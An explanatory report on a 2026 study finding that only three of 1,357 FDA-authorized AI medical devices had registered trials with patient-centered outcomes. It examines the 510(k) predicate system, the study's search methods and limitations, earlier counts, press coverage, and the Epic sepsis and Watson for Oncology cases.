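# Responses to the 2026 finding that FDA-authorized AI devices lack patient outcome testing

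## How AI devices reach US clinics and what the August 2026 study reported

Companies generally need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for reading medical scans in the United States. The FDA keeps a public list of authorized devices that use artificial intelligence (AI). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for clinical trials of the AI devices they could identify by 5 December 2025. They published their review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, in PLOS Digital Health on 19 August 2026.

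The researchers started with 1,357 devices and found registered trials for 34 (2.5%). Twelve (0.9%) had results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials, and twelve (0.9%) had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a trial that measured patient-centered outcomes, meaning effects that patients experience themselves, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

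The other 1,354 devices lack a public trial of whether patients fared better when their doctors used them. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that most devices were evaluated with accuracy tests on stored data or similar indirect measures. The search covered public registers and FDA summaries, so it would have missed studies that companies did not make public.

### Risk classes and the three routes to market

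The FDA's requirements depend mostly on risk. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a June 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the agency puts low-risk devices in class I, moderate-risk in class II and high-risk in class III. Makers in every class must register, list their products, run a quality system and report adverse events, but what they must show before the first sale varies.

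Most AI devices are in class II and go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The applicant picks a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. An applicant who can show equivalence by other means does not have to run a clinical trial.

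The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device with no counterpart on the market can file a De Novo request and must show, without relying on a predicate, that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA puts the new type of device in class II, it sets "special controls", requirements that everyone who later sells a device of that type must meet. The controls for software that analyzes images from swallowed camera capsules, for instance, address algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Once the FDA has classified a De Novo device, other makers can name it as their predicate and use the lighter 510(k) process, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains.

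Class III devices need premarket approval. The maker has to supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often means running trials.

Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist at Kaiser Permanente, and his colleagues found from the FDA's list that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorized by the end of 2025, or 96%, came through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA can exempt a type of class II device from 510(k) review, but in April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

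Much hospital software never enters this system. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative software, electronic patient records and general wellness products from the legal definition of a device. It also removed some decision-support software, on conditions that include the clinician being able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. AI tools of these kinds are not on the FDA's list or among the study's 1,357 devices.

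### One imaging tool's application

Scaida BrainCT-ICH software checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Its maker, mlHealth 360 of British Columbia, applied through 510(k), and the FDA cleared it on 25 November 2025. The clearance probably came too late for the study's list, but the FDA (2025) has published the clearance letter with the maker's summary, and the file is short enough to read in full.

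A hospital's worklist program sends the tool head scans of patients aged 22 or over. If the tool detects a possible bleed, it returns an alert so that a radiologist can open that scan sooner. It does not identify the type of bleed, make a diagnosis or remove any scans from the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

mlHealth 360 named InferRead CT Stroke.AI, an older product that also flags suspected bleeds, as its predicate. The company compared the two in a table of 24 characteristics and marked 23 of them "Same". The one difference it listed is that InferRead shows the radiologist a preview image and Scaida does not. Eight of the rows, including sterility and electrical safety, concern physical hardware and do not apply to software. For both products, the company described the algorithm that determines whether a scan is flagged as "AI algorithm with database of images".

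The company also submitted results from a test on 294 existing scans from three US institutions, two of them independent of the data used in development. Three neuroradiologists decided which scans showed a bleed. The software flagged 86.7% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and correctly left 88.7% of the scans without one unflagged (its specificity). It missed about 25 of 188 bleeds and raised about 12 false alarms on 106 clear scans. The company had decided beforehand that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80% on both measures. The lower ends were 81.1% and 81.2%, so the device narrowly passed.

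Bleeds made up 64% of the test scans, surely a much larger share than in ordinary practice. About 93% of alerts in the test sample were correct, but if only one scan in ten showed a bleed, a little under half would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

In its summary, mlHealth 360 stated that it had conducted no clinical tests because its other tests had already shown equivalence, and the FDA accepted that. FDA reviewers see more than the public does. On the page for its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency warns that the public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. The mlHealth 360 summary reports how often the software agreed with three specialists, but not whether patients got treatment sooner or survived more often.

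### How a chain of predicates carries a gap forward

InferRead CT Stroke.AI had itself come through 510(k), according to Innolitics's digest of its FDA summary, so its maker had also pointed to an earlier device. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence spread along such chains of comparison. If the first bleed detector enters the market on accuracy data alone, the maker of a second can show that its product is about as accurate, and the maker of a third can show that it matches the second. Every comparison can be sound even though nobody has checked whether patients do better, because no step requires it. Had the first maker run a trial and shown that its tool saved lives, later makers could at least have argued that theirs would too.

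Applicants sometimes also reuse a benchmark from the predicate device. The maker of Triage ICH, another bleed detector, measured how quickly its software raised an alert. According to Innolitics, the maker used the time reported for the predicate in its comparison with ordinary care.

A new device also doesn't have to look for the same thing as its predicate. On 3 March 2026 the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise, which flags acute infarcts (areas of brain tissue that have died for lack of blood) on CT scans. Its predicate, Rapid NCCT Stroke, flags bleeds and blocked large arteries. In the summary published by the FDA (2026), the maker, Harrison-AI Medical, lists this as a difference but states that it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and offers an accuracy study in support. The difference is modest, since a blocked artery can cause an infarct, but such differences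 could add up over several generations of devices.

It is harder to tell how far this mechanism explains the study's numbers. Abulibdeh and colleagues use the way the rule works to show how a gap can spread, but they do not trace individual chains or measure how often it has. A predicate also brings some evidence with it. mlHealth 360 reported that FDA databases held no design-related recalls or adverse events for InferRead, which is mildly reassuring about safety but has no bearing on benefit. If a chain begins with a De Novo device, that device's maker had to demonstrate safety and effectiveness to the FDA, though not necessarily with evidence on patient outcomes.

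### What counts as a patient-centered outcome

Abulibdeh and colleagues classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the main result it planned in advance to measure. They called an endpoint patient-centered if it directly reflected survival, safety, well-being or the ability to function. Such endpoints included death, major illness such as stroke or heart attack, validated quality-of-life scores, disability scores, return to work and hospital admissions. For a bleed detector, a trial with a patient-centered endpoint could compare death or disability among patients at hospitals that use the alerts and hospitals that do not.

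A surrogate endpoint, such as Scaida's sensitivity of 86.7%, stands in for an outcome of that kind. High sensitivity helps patients only if the radiologist opens the flagged scan sooner than she otherwise would have, the treating doctor acts on the reading, and the earlier treatment does some good. In a hospital where radiologists already read every emergency scan within minutes, a very accurate tool might change nothing. The researchers classified measures of process, such as workflow efficiency, separately. Of the 34 trials, 28 had surrogate primary endpoints, three had process endpoints and three had patient-centered ones.

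Studies of a device can also be retrospective or prospective. In retrospective validation, researchers run the device on data that already existed when they planned the test, as mlHealth 360 did with its 294 scans. In a prospective trial, they fix the question and methods first and then follow new patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the example of MASAI, a randomized trial of breast cancer screening that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. Its investigators described it as a screening accuracy study. A trial can therefore be prospective, and even randomized, and still have a surrogate as its main result. This is a large part of why only three of the 34 devices with trials count as tested for patient outcomes.

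### Where the devices and the trials are

Radiology dominates the count of devices and barely figures in the count of trials.

| Specialty | Devices with registered trials | All devices | Share with trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 3 | 1,059 | 0.3% |
| Cardiovascular | 12 | 126 | 9.5% |
| Neurology | 6 | 62 | 9.7% |
| Anesthesiology | 0 | 22 | 0% |
| Other | 13 | 88 | 14.8% |
| Total | 34 | 1,357 | 2.5% |

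Outside radiology, 31 of 298 devices, or about one in ten, had a registered trial. The overall figure of 2.5% therefore mainly reflects imaging software. The study did not test why the rate is lower in radiology, but a plausible reason is that hospitals hold large archives of old scans, so a maker can measure accuracy cheaply without recruiting patients, and that radiology has more predicates than any other field. Abulibdeh and colleagues advise caution in comparing specialties because several have so few trials.

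The FDA's list has since grown. The agency updated it on 16 June and 4 September 2026, according to its news log, *CDRH New* (2026). In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list that September, 257 more than the study covered. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of the devices.

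These totals are all approximate. The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching their public summaries and classifications for AI-related terms, and it says the list is not comprehensive. The list also lags behind the agency's decisions. The early December 2025 update, just before the study's cutoff, added only devices authorized by the end of September, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*. That delay probably explains most of the difference between the study's 1,357 devices and the 1,430 that Golshani and colleagues later counted for the period through 2025.

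### The order of events

The FDA was already consulting on AI devices when the study came out, so comments made in those consultations may not be responses to it.

- **September 2025:** The FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, with replies due in December.
- **18 August 2026:** The FDA issued a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that composes text or other content, as chatbots do.
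- **19 August 2026:** PLOS Digital Health published the study.
- **19 October 2026:** The comment period on the discussion paper ended.

The discussion paper came out a day before the study, so it was not a reply to it. It deals with devices that use generative AI, which the study could hardly have covered because, as Mesko reports, the FDA had still not authorized any by September 2026. The comment period ran for two months after the study appeared, so people who commented then could have drawn on its findings.

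## How the study counted trials and what it could have missed

Abulibdeh and colleagues relied mostly on automated searches and did not read the medical literature on all 1,357 devices. They could count a trial only if someone had registered it and the searches linked it to a device. The reliability of their figure of three depends on what the searches missed and which endpoints the team accepted as patient-centered.

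### The search, step by step

The team worked through five steps:

1. They merged the FDA's list with AI Central, a catalogue of AI products run by the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute. They removed duplicates by comparing makers' names, device names and FDA submission numbers.
2. An automated search of PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, combined each device's name and maker with outcome terms: mortality, morbidity, length of stay, readmission and complications.
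3. An automated scraper went through the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and pulled out any ClinicalTrials.gov registration numbers. The researchers then checked these by hand.
4. They searched PubMed again, this time for each registration number, to find papers reporting those trials.
5. Reviewers read the registry entries, recorded each trial's size, exclusions and sponsor, and classified the trial by its primary endpoint alone.

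Step 3 mattered most because the team included a trial only if it was on ClinicalTrials.gov and linked to a device. The links came from the 510(k) summaries. The team gives no separate total for the papers found in step 2. A published outcome study of a device with no registered trial therefore seems to have added nothing to the count.

The summary for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, the bleed detector described in the previous section, reports no clinical tests. A scraper would find no registration number there, so the device would count as having no trial, which may well be correct. But the maker, mlHealth 360, wrote the summary as part of its application. If it registered a trial next year to see whether the alerts reduce deaths, the summary would not change, and the same search would miss the trial.

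The reviewers could also have made errors in step 5. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not measure how often their reviewers agreed, because they considered items such as sample size and endpoint classification mostly objective. Sample size is, but classifying an endpoint can take judgment. For example, the researchers treat length of stay as an outcome term in the PubMed search, as a process measure when sorting the trials (unless it was linked to a clinical event), and as a patient-centered outcome in their recommendations. The patient-centered group had only three trials, so a different decision about one trial would change the headline number by a third.

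### The 34 trials

The search produced 34 devices with registered trials, and the team analyzed one trial for each.

| Feature | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Primary endpoint | 28 surrogate, 3 process, 3 patient-centered |
| Participants | 9 with fewer than 100, 16 with 100 to 500, 9 with more than 500 |
| Clinical task | 20 diagnosis, 7 screening, 3 treatment guidance, 4 other |
| Sponsor | 32 industry, 1 academic, 1 partnership |
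| Location | 23 US only, 10 international, 1 unknown |
| Results for subgroups of patients | 9 reported some, 23 reported none, 2 unclear |
| Study design | 30 prospective, 4 retrospective |

Twenty-five of the 34 trials had 500 participants or fewer. A few hundred scans are enough to estimate a detector's sensitivity fairly precisely, but a trial of that size would rarely pick up a difference in deaths. Only nine trials reported any results by subgroup. Five reported them by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity, with some trials counted more than once. None reported results by language.

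Some of the percentages in the article are based on very few trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that 33% of radiology trials (one of three) and 42% of cardiovascular trials (five of twelve) excluded pregnant women.

Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. The researchers see this as a source of bias in the evidence, and it may be, but their method would have produced a high figure anyway. They took trial registration numbers from documents that companies wrote to support their own applications. A company has more reason to cite a trial it paid for than one that a university ran independently, perhaps years later.

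Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as "registered prospective trials", but their table classes four as retrospective. They may mean that the sponsors registered the trials in advance, which is possible even for a test on stored data. If "prospective" has its usual meaning, the number of devices with such trials falls from 34 to 30, or 2.2% of the total. The abstract also describes 62% of the studies, which would be 21 of the 34, as observational, meaning that researchers recorded what happened without assigning patients to different kinds of care. Neither of the article's two tables divides the trials that way.

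The main text does not name the three devices with patient-centered trials or report whether patients did better. It describes the three trials only as having modest sample sizes and limited geographic diversity. The identifiers for all the trials are in a spreadsheet that accompanies the article. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the article's authors, pointed radiologists to the spreadsheet. Three radiology devices had registered trials of any kind, but the article does not identify them as the three with patient-centered endpoints.

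It is also unclear whether all three trials have finished. The team included registered trials whether or not anyone had posted or published results, and sponsors name the primary endpoint when they register, so a trial could count before it had results. The article's funnel diagram places the three devices below the twelve with peer-reviewed publications, which suggests that all three trials had been published, but the classification rule does not require publication. If one of the trials is still running or ended without results, fewer than three devices have been through a completed test.

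### Trials outside the search

The most obvious trials the study could have missed are those that began after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have missed trials because they could not get the full text of every 510(k) summary, as well as any studies that companies kept private. They chose not to search systematically for published studies that were never registered, because they wanted to assess how openly companies register trials. As a result, the count measures registration as well as testing.

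The FDA's documents are also hard to search automatically. In *FDA AI Search*, Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) describe a tool they built because the agency's list gives little information about each device and links to PDF summaries that users cannot search together. They had to scrape the device information and use a language model to extract features from it. A registration number is easier to search for than a device description because it has a fixed format, but a search can find it only if the maker included it.

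The study could also have missed trials of devices that reached the market through De Novo or premarket approval. Abulibdeh and colleagues mention only 510(k) summaries as the source of their trial numbers, and these devices have different public documents. If the scraper skipped those documents, it skipped the devices whose makers had to give the FDA the most evidence. Mesko counted only 61 such devices on the September 2026 list, but the study's total was three trials, so a few missed trials could double it.

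Companies also don't have to register every study. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm, argues that ClinicalTrials.gov probably covers mainly devices that pose a significant risk, because sponsors of lower-risk studies don't have to register them. He points out that many 510(k) devices never go through a trial that triggers registration. A device missing from the register may therefore have been studied, and its maker may have broken no rule by leaving the study out.

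An earlier project gives some idea of how much the search may have missed in total. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023. Six members of the team extracted data from the FDA's summaries by hand and found 53 devices with prospective data, four of which also had retrospective data. Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 devices with registered trials on a list nearly twice as long. Most of the 53 probably had accuracy studies, many of which may never have needed registering, so the comparison gives little indication of how many outcome trials exist. It does suggest that a search for registration numbers misses a large share of prospective studies, including some that makers describe in the documents the scraper searched.

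The gap is wider for publications. Lin and colleagues searched two databases of medical papers, up to three times per device, using the names of devices, makers and institutions. They found papers analyzing the performance of 272 of the 691 devices, or 39%. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 12 of 1,357, or 0.9%, because they included only papers that they could trace from the registration number of one of the 34 trials. Their search would miss a paper whose PubMed record lacks that number. The number of AI devices with some published research must be in the hundreds.

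### Whether the search would have found MASAI

MASAI, the Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, is a useful test of the method because it is large, well known and involves a product on the US market. The trial used version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The FDA has cleared that version, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*.

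The scraper would have found MASAI only if ScreenPoint had put the trial's registration number in a 510(k) summary, which clearance does not require. The PubMed search might have missed it because the title of the trial's 2023 safety report does not include the product's name, its maker's name, or any of the outcome terms the team used. Abulibdeh and colleagues knew of the trial, since they cite that report in their introduction, but they built the count from linked registrations.

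If the search did find MASAI, the trial would probably count as one with a surrogate endpoint under the rule that Abulibdeh and colleagues set. Its main comparison concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them with AI support, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers use the interval cancer rate mainly to judge how many cancers screening missed, which makes it closer to a measure of accuracy, although a woman does experience an interval cancer and one could call it major illness. Adding MASAI would raise the number of devices with trials by one and most likely leave the three unchanged.

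Other randomized trials raise the same issue. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in tasks like spotting abnormalities in breast screening and colonoscopy, and notes that researchers have tested both in randomized trials. A trial would not count among the three if its primary endpoint was detection or if it measured deaths only as a secondary outcome.

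Transpara also shows how hard it is to define a single device. The FDA has since cleared version 2.1, which has a changed architecture and more varied training data, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. Abulibdeh and colleagues used submission numbers to remove duplicates, so two versions with separate clearances could well count as two devices. A trial of the first would then leave the second listed as untested. That is partly reasonable, because a new version may perform differently. But a company that ran one good outcome trial and then released four separately cleared updates would add one tested device and four untested ones to the count.

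### Why earlier counts differ

Three earlier teams had counted studies of AI devices and reached figures that look much higher. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 devices, MedTech Dive reported in 2024. They found validation data for 292 and classed 148 as prospectively tested, 22 of them in randomized trials. A year later, Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 of those at the time of clearance, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. Lin and colleagues made the third count.

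| Account of the count | Devices | What the researchers counted | Devices that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedTech Dive | 521 | Prospective validation | 148 (28%) |
| | | Randomized trials | 22 (4.2%) |
| Hayes | 903 | Clinical performance studies at clearance | 505 (55.9%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Randomized trials reported in FDA summaries | 6 (0.9%) |
| | | Patient outcomes reported in FDA summaries | 3 (0.4%) |
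| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Linked registered trials | 34 (2.5%) |
| | | Linked registered trials with a patient-centered primary endpoint | 3 (0.2%) |

The shares do not show that the evidence got worse over time. The four lists must overlap heavily, since all of them come from the FDA's authorizations, and the teams counted different things. A clinical performance study can be a test of accuracy on stored scans, so 56% of devices can have one while hardly any have an outcome trial. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues defined prospective testing broadly, counting any device that researchers had tested in patient care or with data collected after the start of a trial, whether or not the study was registered.

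Definitions and sources affect even the count of randomized trials, which ought to be the easiest kind of study to recognize. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found randomized trials for 22 devices. Lin and colleagues found them for only 6, although their list of devices was longer. They took study designs only from FDA summaries, and 323 of the 691 summaries did not give a design, so they would have missed any randomized trial of those 323 devices.

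Both teams arrived at the number three, but they measured different things, so one result does not confirm the other. Lin and colleagues counted summaries that reported any patient outcome, and they give vital signs and overall survival as examples. Abulibdeh and colleagues would class a vital sign as a surrogate unless it was linked to a clinical outcome. They also required a registered trial with the outcome as its primary endpoint. The devices in the two groups may or may not be the same. Both teams started from the FDA's public files and found very little there about how patients fared.

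### Which devices belong in the comparison

The total of 1,357 includes some devices for which an outcome trial would make little sense. The FDA's list includes large machines in which AI is one feature among many, such as a Siemens family of PET/CT scanners that Lin and colleagues examined. Few doctors would ask for a trial of whether an image-processing feature in a scanner reduces deaths, but they might reasonably ask for one if software is used to decide which patients a specialist sees first or to guide treatment.

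The study does not break down its results by risk, which would help to separate these cases. Abulibdeh and colleagues state that they did not systematically record each device's risk class, its route to market, how far it acts on its own or how closely a physician oversees it. (Elsewhere in the article they refer readers to a supplementary breakdown by route, which seems inconsistent with this statement.) Readers therefore cannot tell from the article whether the 1,323 devices without a registered trial are almost all moderate-risk or include many high-risk products, which would be much more worrying.

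The study also has no comparison group of devices without AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work showing that evidence for conventional devices was also weak. Since the 510(k) route does not generally require outcome trials, a similar search on ordinary scanners or infusion pumps might also find such trials for only a tiny percentage of devices. The finding would then be mostly about the 510(k) route, with AI devices as one example. The researchers argue that the speed of AI clearances and the growing reach of these products make the gap "uniquely pressing", but that is a judgment about its importance, and their data cannot show that the gap is larger for AI.

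Rodrigo Gameiro, a researcher who works with MIT Critical Data, the consortium behind the study, is tracing the predicates of AI devices back to their origins. He told Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, that one recent device led back to a product already on sale when the modern US device rules took effect in 1976. One chain gives little indication of how common this is, but a full set would show how often a lack of evidence goes back to the first device in the chain. The August study could not show this.

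### What the number three measures

The count of three includes only devices for which the team found a registered trial with a patient-centered primary endpoint. Journalists have often described it more broadly. HealthDay said the study counted devices "evaluated for clinical effectiveness", and TechTarget titled its article *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). Both phrases could cover trials that the researchers excluded, such as one showing that radiologists found more cancers with the software. AuntMinnie's reporter wrote that most of the tools had not been tested on patient outcomes "prior to regulatory clearance". The researchers set no such time limit, but they took trial numbers from documents written for clearance, so that wording may describe what they captured better than their own title does.

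ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) is more careful. It specifies that the three devices had primary outcomes directly related to patients' health, and adds that the findings do not show the other devices to be unsafe or ineffective. A device can also be among the three without having helped anyone. The endpoint rule counts serious adverse events as major illness, so a trial designed only to show that a device does no harm could qualify.

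Three is probably too low an estimate of all the outcome trials ever run on these devices, but only a very large undercount would change the broad picture. If the search missed nine out of every ten such trials, the true figure would be 30 devices, or 2.2%. The 2024 review gives another rough ceiling. Even if all 22 of its devices with randomized trials had patient-centered primary endpoints, which is very unlikely, they would make up 4.2% of its 521 devices. On either assumption, more than 95% of devices would still lack a trial of this kind.

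No one seems to have published a critique or correction of the count by early December 2026. Researchers could check it with fairly little work by drawing a random sample of a few hundred devices from the study's list and searching trial registers and the medical literature by hand for trials of each one. This would show how many trials the scraper missed for those devices and whether any of the missed trials measured patient outcomes.

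## What clinicians and researchers concluded from the finding

Medical publications began covering the study within two days, and their writers mostly agreed that FDA clearance does not show that a device helps patients. In *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (21 August 2026), the clinical reference service epocrates told clinicians to treat clearance as a minimum standard. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the study's authors, told AuntMinnie that his team had expected thin evidence but "did not expect three". He called clearance the beginning of due diligence and suggested questions for radiologists to ask vendors.

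In *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, published on the news site 2 Minute Medicine on 10 September, Deepti Shroff (2026) argued that doctors are not repeating the FDA's work when they ask for prospective evidence on an authorized algorithm their hospital is bringing in, because authorization and clinical validation establish different things. Five days later, in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*, the emergency physician Sam Ashoo (2026) admitted that he had sometimes assumed a cleared device must work. He argued that regulatory status describes the FDA's actions rather than the device's effects.

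On 16 September, a news report in ASCO AI in Oncology applied the finding to cancer care, where a tool may find or classify tumors better without improving treatment or extending survival. The site belongs to the American Society of Clinical Oncology, but the report is not a position of the society. The Medical Republic, an Australian news site for doctors, ran a sarcastic column titled *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, with the subheading "Oh cool. Is this just how it is now?"

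Some researchers had raised related concerns before the study. George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, worked on the earlier count of 903 devices. In April 2025, RAPS (2025) quoted his team's warning that a device validated in one country might not perform as well on patients in another.

### What the study supports

Readers can conclude from the figure of three only that public evidence does not show whether the other devices help patients. The study does not establish that those devices do not work or that nobody tested them before clearance.

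A device without an outcome trial may help patients, harm them or make no difference, so the study cannot show that the devices do not work. Shroff and ASCO AI in Oncology both state this.

Abulibdeh and colleagues mostly argue that without public outcome data, clinicians, hospitals and patients cannot judge for themselves whether a device improves care. They add that missing publications do not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA also gets reports from manufacturers that the public does not see. The team told AuntMinnie that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". Elsewhere they use stronger language, writing that patients "bear the risks of unproven technologies".

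Some coverage could leave readers thinking that nobody had tested the devices at all. BlackDoctor's *AI Medical Devices Are Moving Faster Than Clinical Validation* uses the same broad wording as HealthDay. Ashoo compared the 510(k) route to filing paperwork. He also wrote that 82% of the devices used diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, but that figure describes only the 34 registered trials.

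Most makers submit some kind of performance test. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that makers reported a retrospective clinical analysis for 68.6% of the devices in that specialty and a formal clinical trial for 8.6%. For the other 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate device. The claim that nobody tested the devices is therefore roughly right for only about a fifth of this group, and only with respect to clinical testing.

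Researchers Diab and Lotter found that validation of radiology AI ranges from nonclinical tests to prospective studies, depending on the device's purpose, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. The preprint *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* distinguishes how rigorous the testing is from how much of it is public, and argues that people sometimes infer weak testing when the real problem is limited disclosure.

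That argument probably applies more to accuracy tests than to outcome trials, because a company that had shown its product saves lives would have a strong reason to publicize the result. The FDA's confidential files therefore probably contain many unpublished accuracy tests but few unpublished outcome trials.

### How an accurate device can fail to help

Shroff lists several ways an accurate algorithm can fail in practice. Clinicians may ignore it, its false positives may lead to unnecessary tests, it may fit badly into the way people work, or the patients may differ from those in the data used to develop it.

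Fewer patients remain at each step between a correct alert and a life saved. In an invented example, 20,000 people have chest CT scans and 1,000 of them have a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists working alone find 800 of the clots. Software finds the same 800 and another 100, so its sensitivity is 90%, compared with 80% for the radiologists.

| Step | Share who reach it (invented) | Patients left |
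|---|---|---|
| The software flags a clot that the radiologist would have missed | | 100 |
| The radiologist looks at the flag and agrees | 70% | 70 |
| The treating doctor starts a drug she would not otherwise have given | 60% | 42 |
| The drug starts early enough to matter | 50% | 21 |
| The patient survives and would have died without the drug | 1 in 7 | 3 |

In this example, raising sensitivity by 10 percentage points raises survival among patients with clots by 0.3 percentage points. False alarms reduce that benefit further. If the software wrongly flags 5% of the 19,000 people without a clot, it produces 950 false alarms. If doctors give a blood thinner to a tenth of these people and one of the 95 dies of bleeding, the net gain falls from three lives to two.

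The shares multiply, so a weakness at any step matters as much as one in the software. If radiologists accepted 35% of the correct flags instead of 70%, the benefit would halve with no change in the software's accuracy. An accuracy test on stored scans measures only the top row of the table.

Researchers have measured some of these steps for real products. The AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a Johns Hopkins tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over two years at five hospitals, the tool raised alerts on nearly 32,000 cases. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of the alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis. The tool caught 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers identified afterwards. These figures show that clinicians paid attention to the alerts and that many were right, but they don't measure how many patients got different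 treatment or survived because of the tool.

How a hospital introduces a tool affects these shares. MedCity News (2026) reported in May on MemorialCare, a health system that adopted a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health. Before switching it on, the company met staff from the emergency departments, inpatient units and intensive care to design workflows that clinicians approved. A MemorialCare doctor called this key to the tool's success. Hospitals that piloted the tool reported less serious illness and shorter stays, according to epocrates. These results are self-reported, and stays could have shortened for other reasons, such as the extra attention to sepsis during the project.

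### The Epic and Watson cases

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model and IBM's Watson for Oncology as warnings. Both products performed badly in independent evaluations, but neither is good evidence about FDA clearance.

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals, and its sepsis model uses data from those records to estimate which patients are developing sepsis. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 28,000 patients. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all inpatients. If 7% of inpatients had sepsis, only about one in eight of the flagged patients would have had it. Ashoo gives the area under the curve as 0.63, which means that if you picked one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

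Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic's tool did not have to go through FDA review before hospitals used it, which contradicts Ashoo's statement that the tool "is FDA-cleared". Abulibdeh and colleagues do not call it cleared, but they introduce it right after recall figures for cleared devices, so a reader could easily assume it was.

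The study and Ashoo both report that more than half of US hospitals use the model, which also looks like a mistake. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a similar figure, 56%, but for the share of hospitals and health systems that use Epic as a software vendor. Pew Charitable Trusts counted 170 hospitals and care providers that had implemented the sepsis tool since 2017. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* puts the number of hospitals in the hundreds, which could be consistent with Pew's count if some of the 170 run several hospitals.

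Ashoo treats the Epic case as a lesson about relying on accuracy without measuring outcomes. But the Michigan test that exposed the problem was an accuracy test, so the case supports independent accuracy testing on a new hospital's patients more than it supports outcome trials.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later finding that Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. Such a model can score well on ordinary accuracy tests, which use stored records, and still give doctors little new information. STAT reports that the model also sent so many alerts in practice that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, and that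 Epic has since released a retooled version.

Watson for Oncology suggested cancer treatments to doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that hospitals abroad adopted it after FDA clearance, but they cite no FDA record, only two studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors. The clearance is unconfirmed, and there is some reason to doubt it, because software that recommends treatments for a doctor to review can fall outside the legal definition of a device.

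Watson's advice matched doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. Ashoo reports this as 12–33% "depending on the cancer type", but the two figures come from different countries, and the study's phrase "as low as 12%" implies that agreement was higher elsewhere. Agreement with local doctors is also not a patient outcome. Doctors in two countries may reasonably choose different treatments because they have different drugs available or follow different guidelines. Low agreement is a good reason to check the software locally before relying on it, but it does not show that patients would have done worse on its advice.

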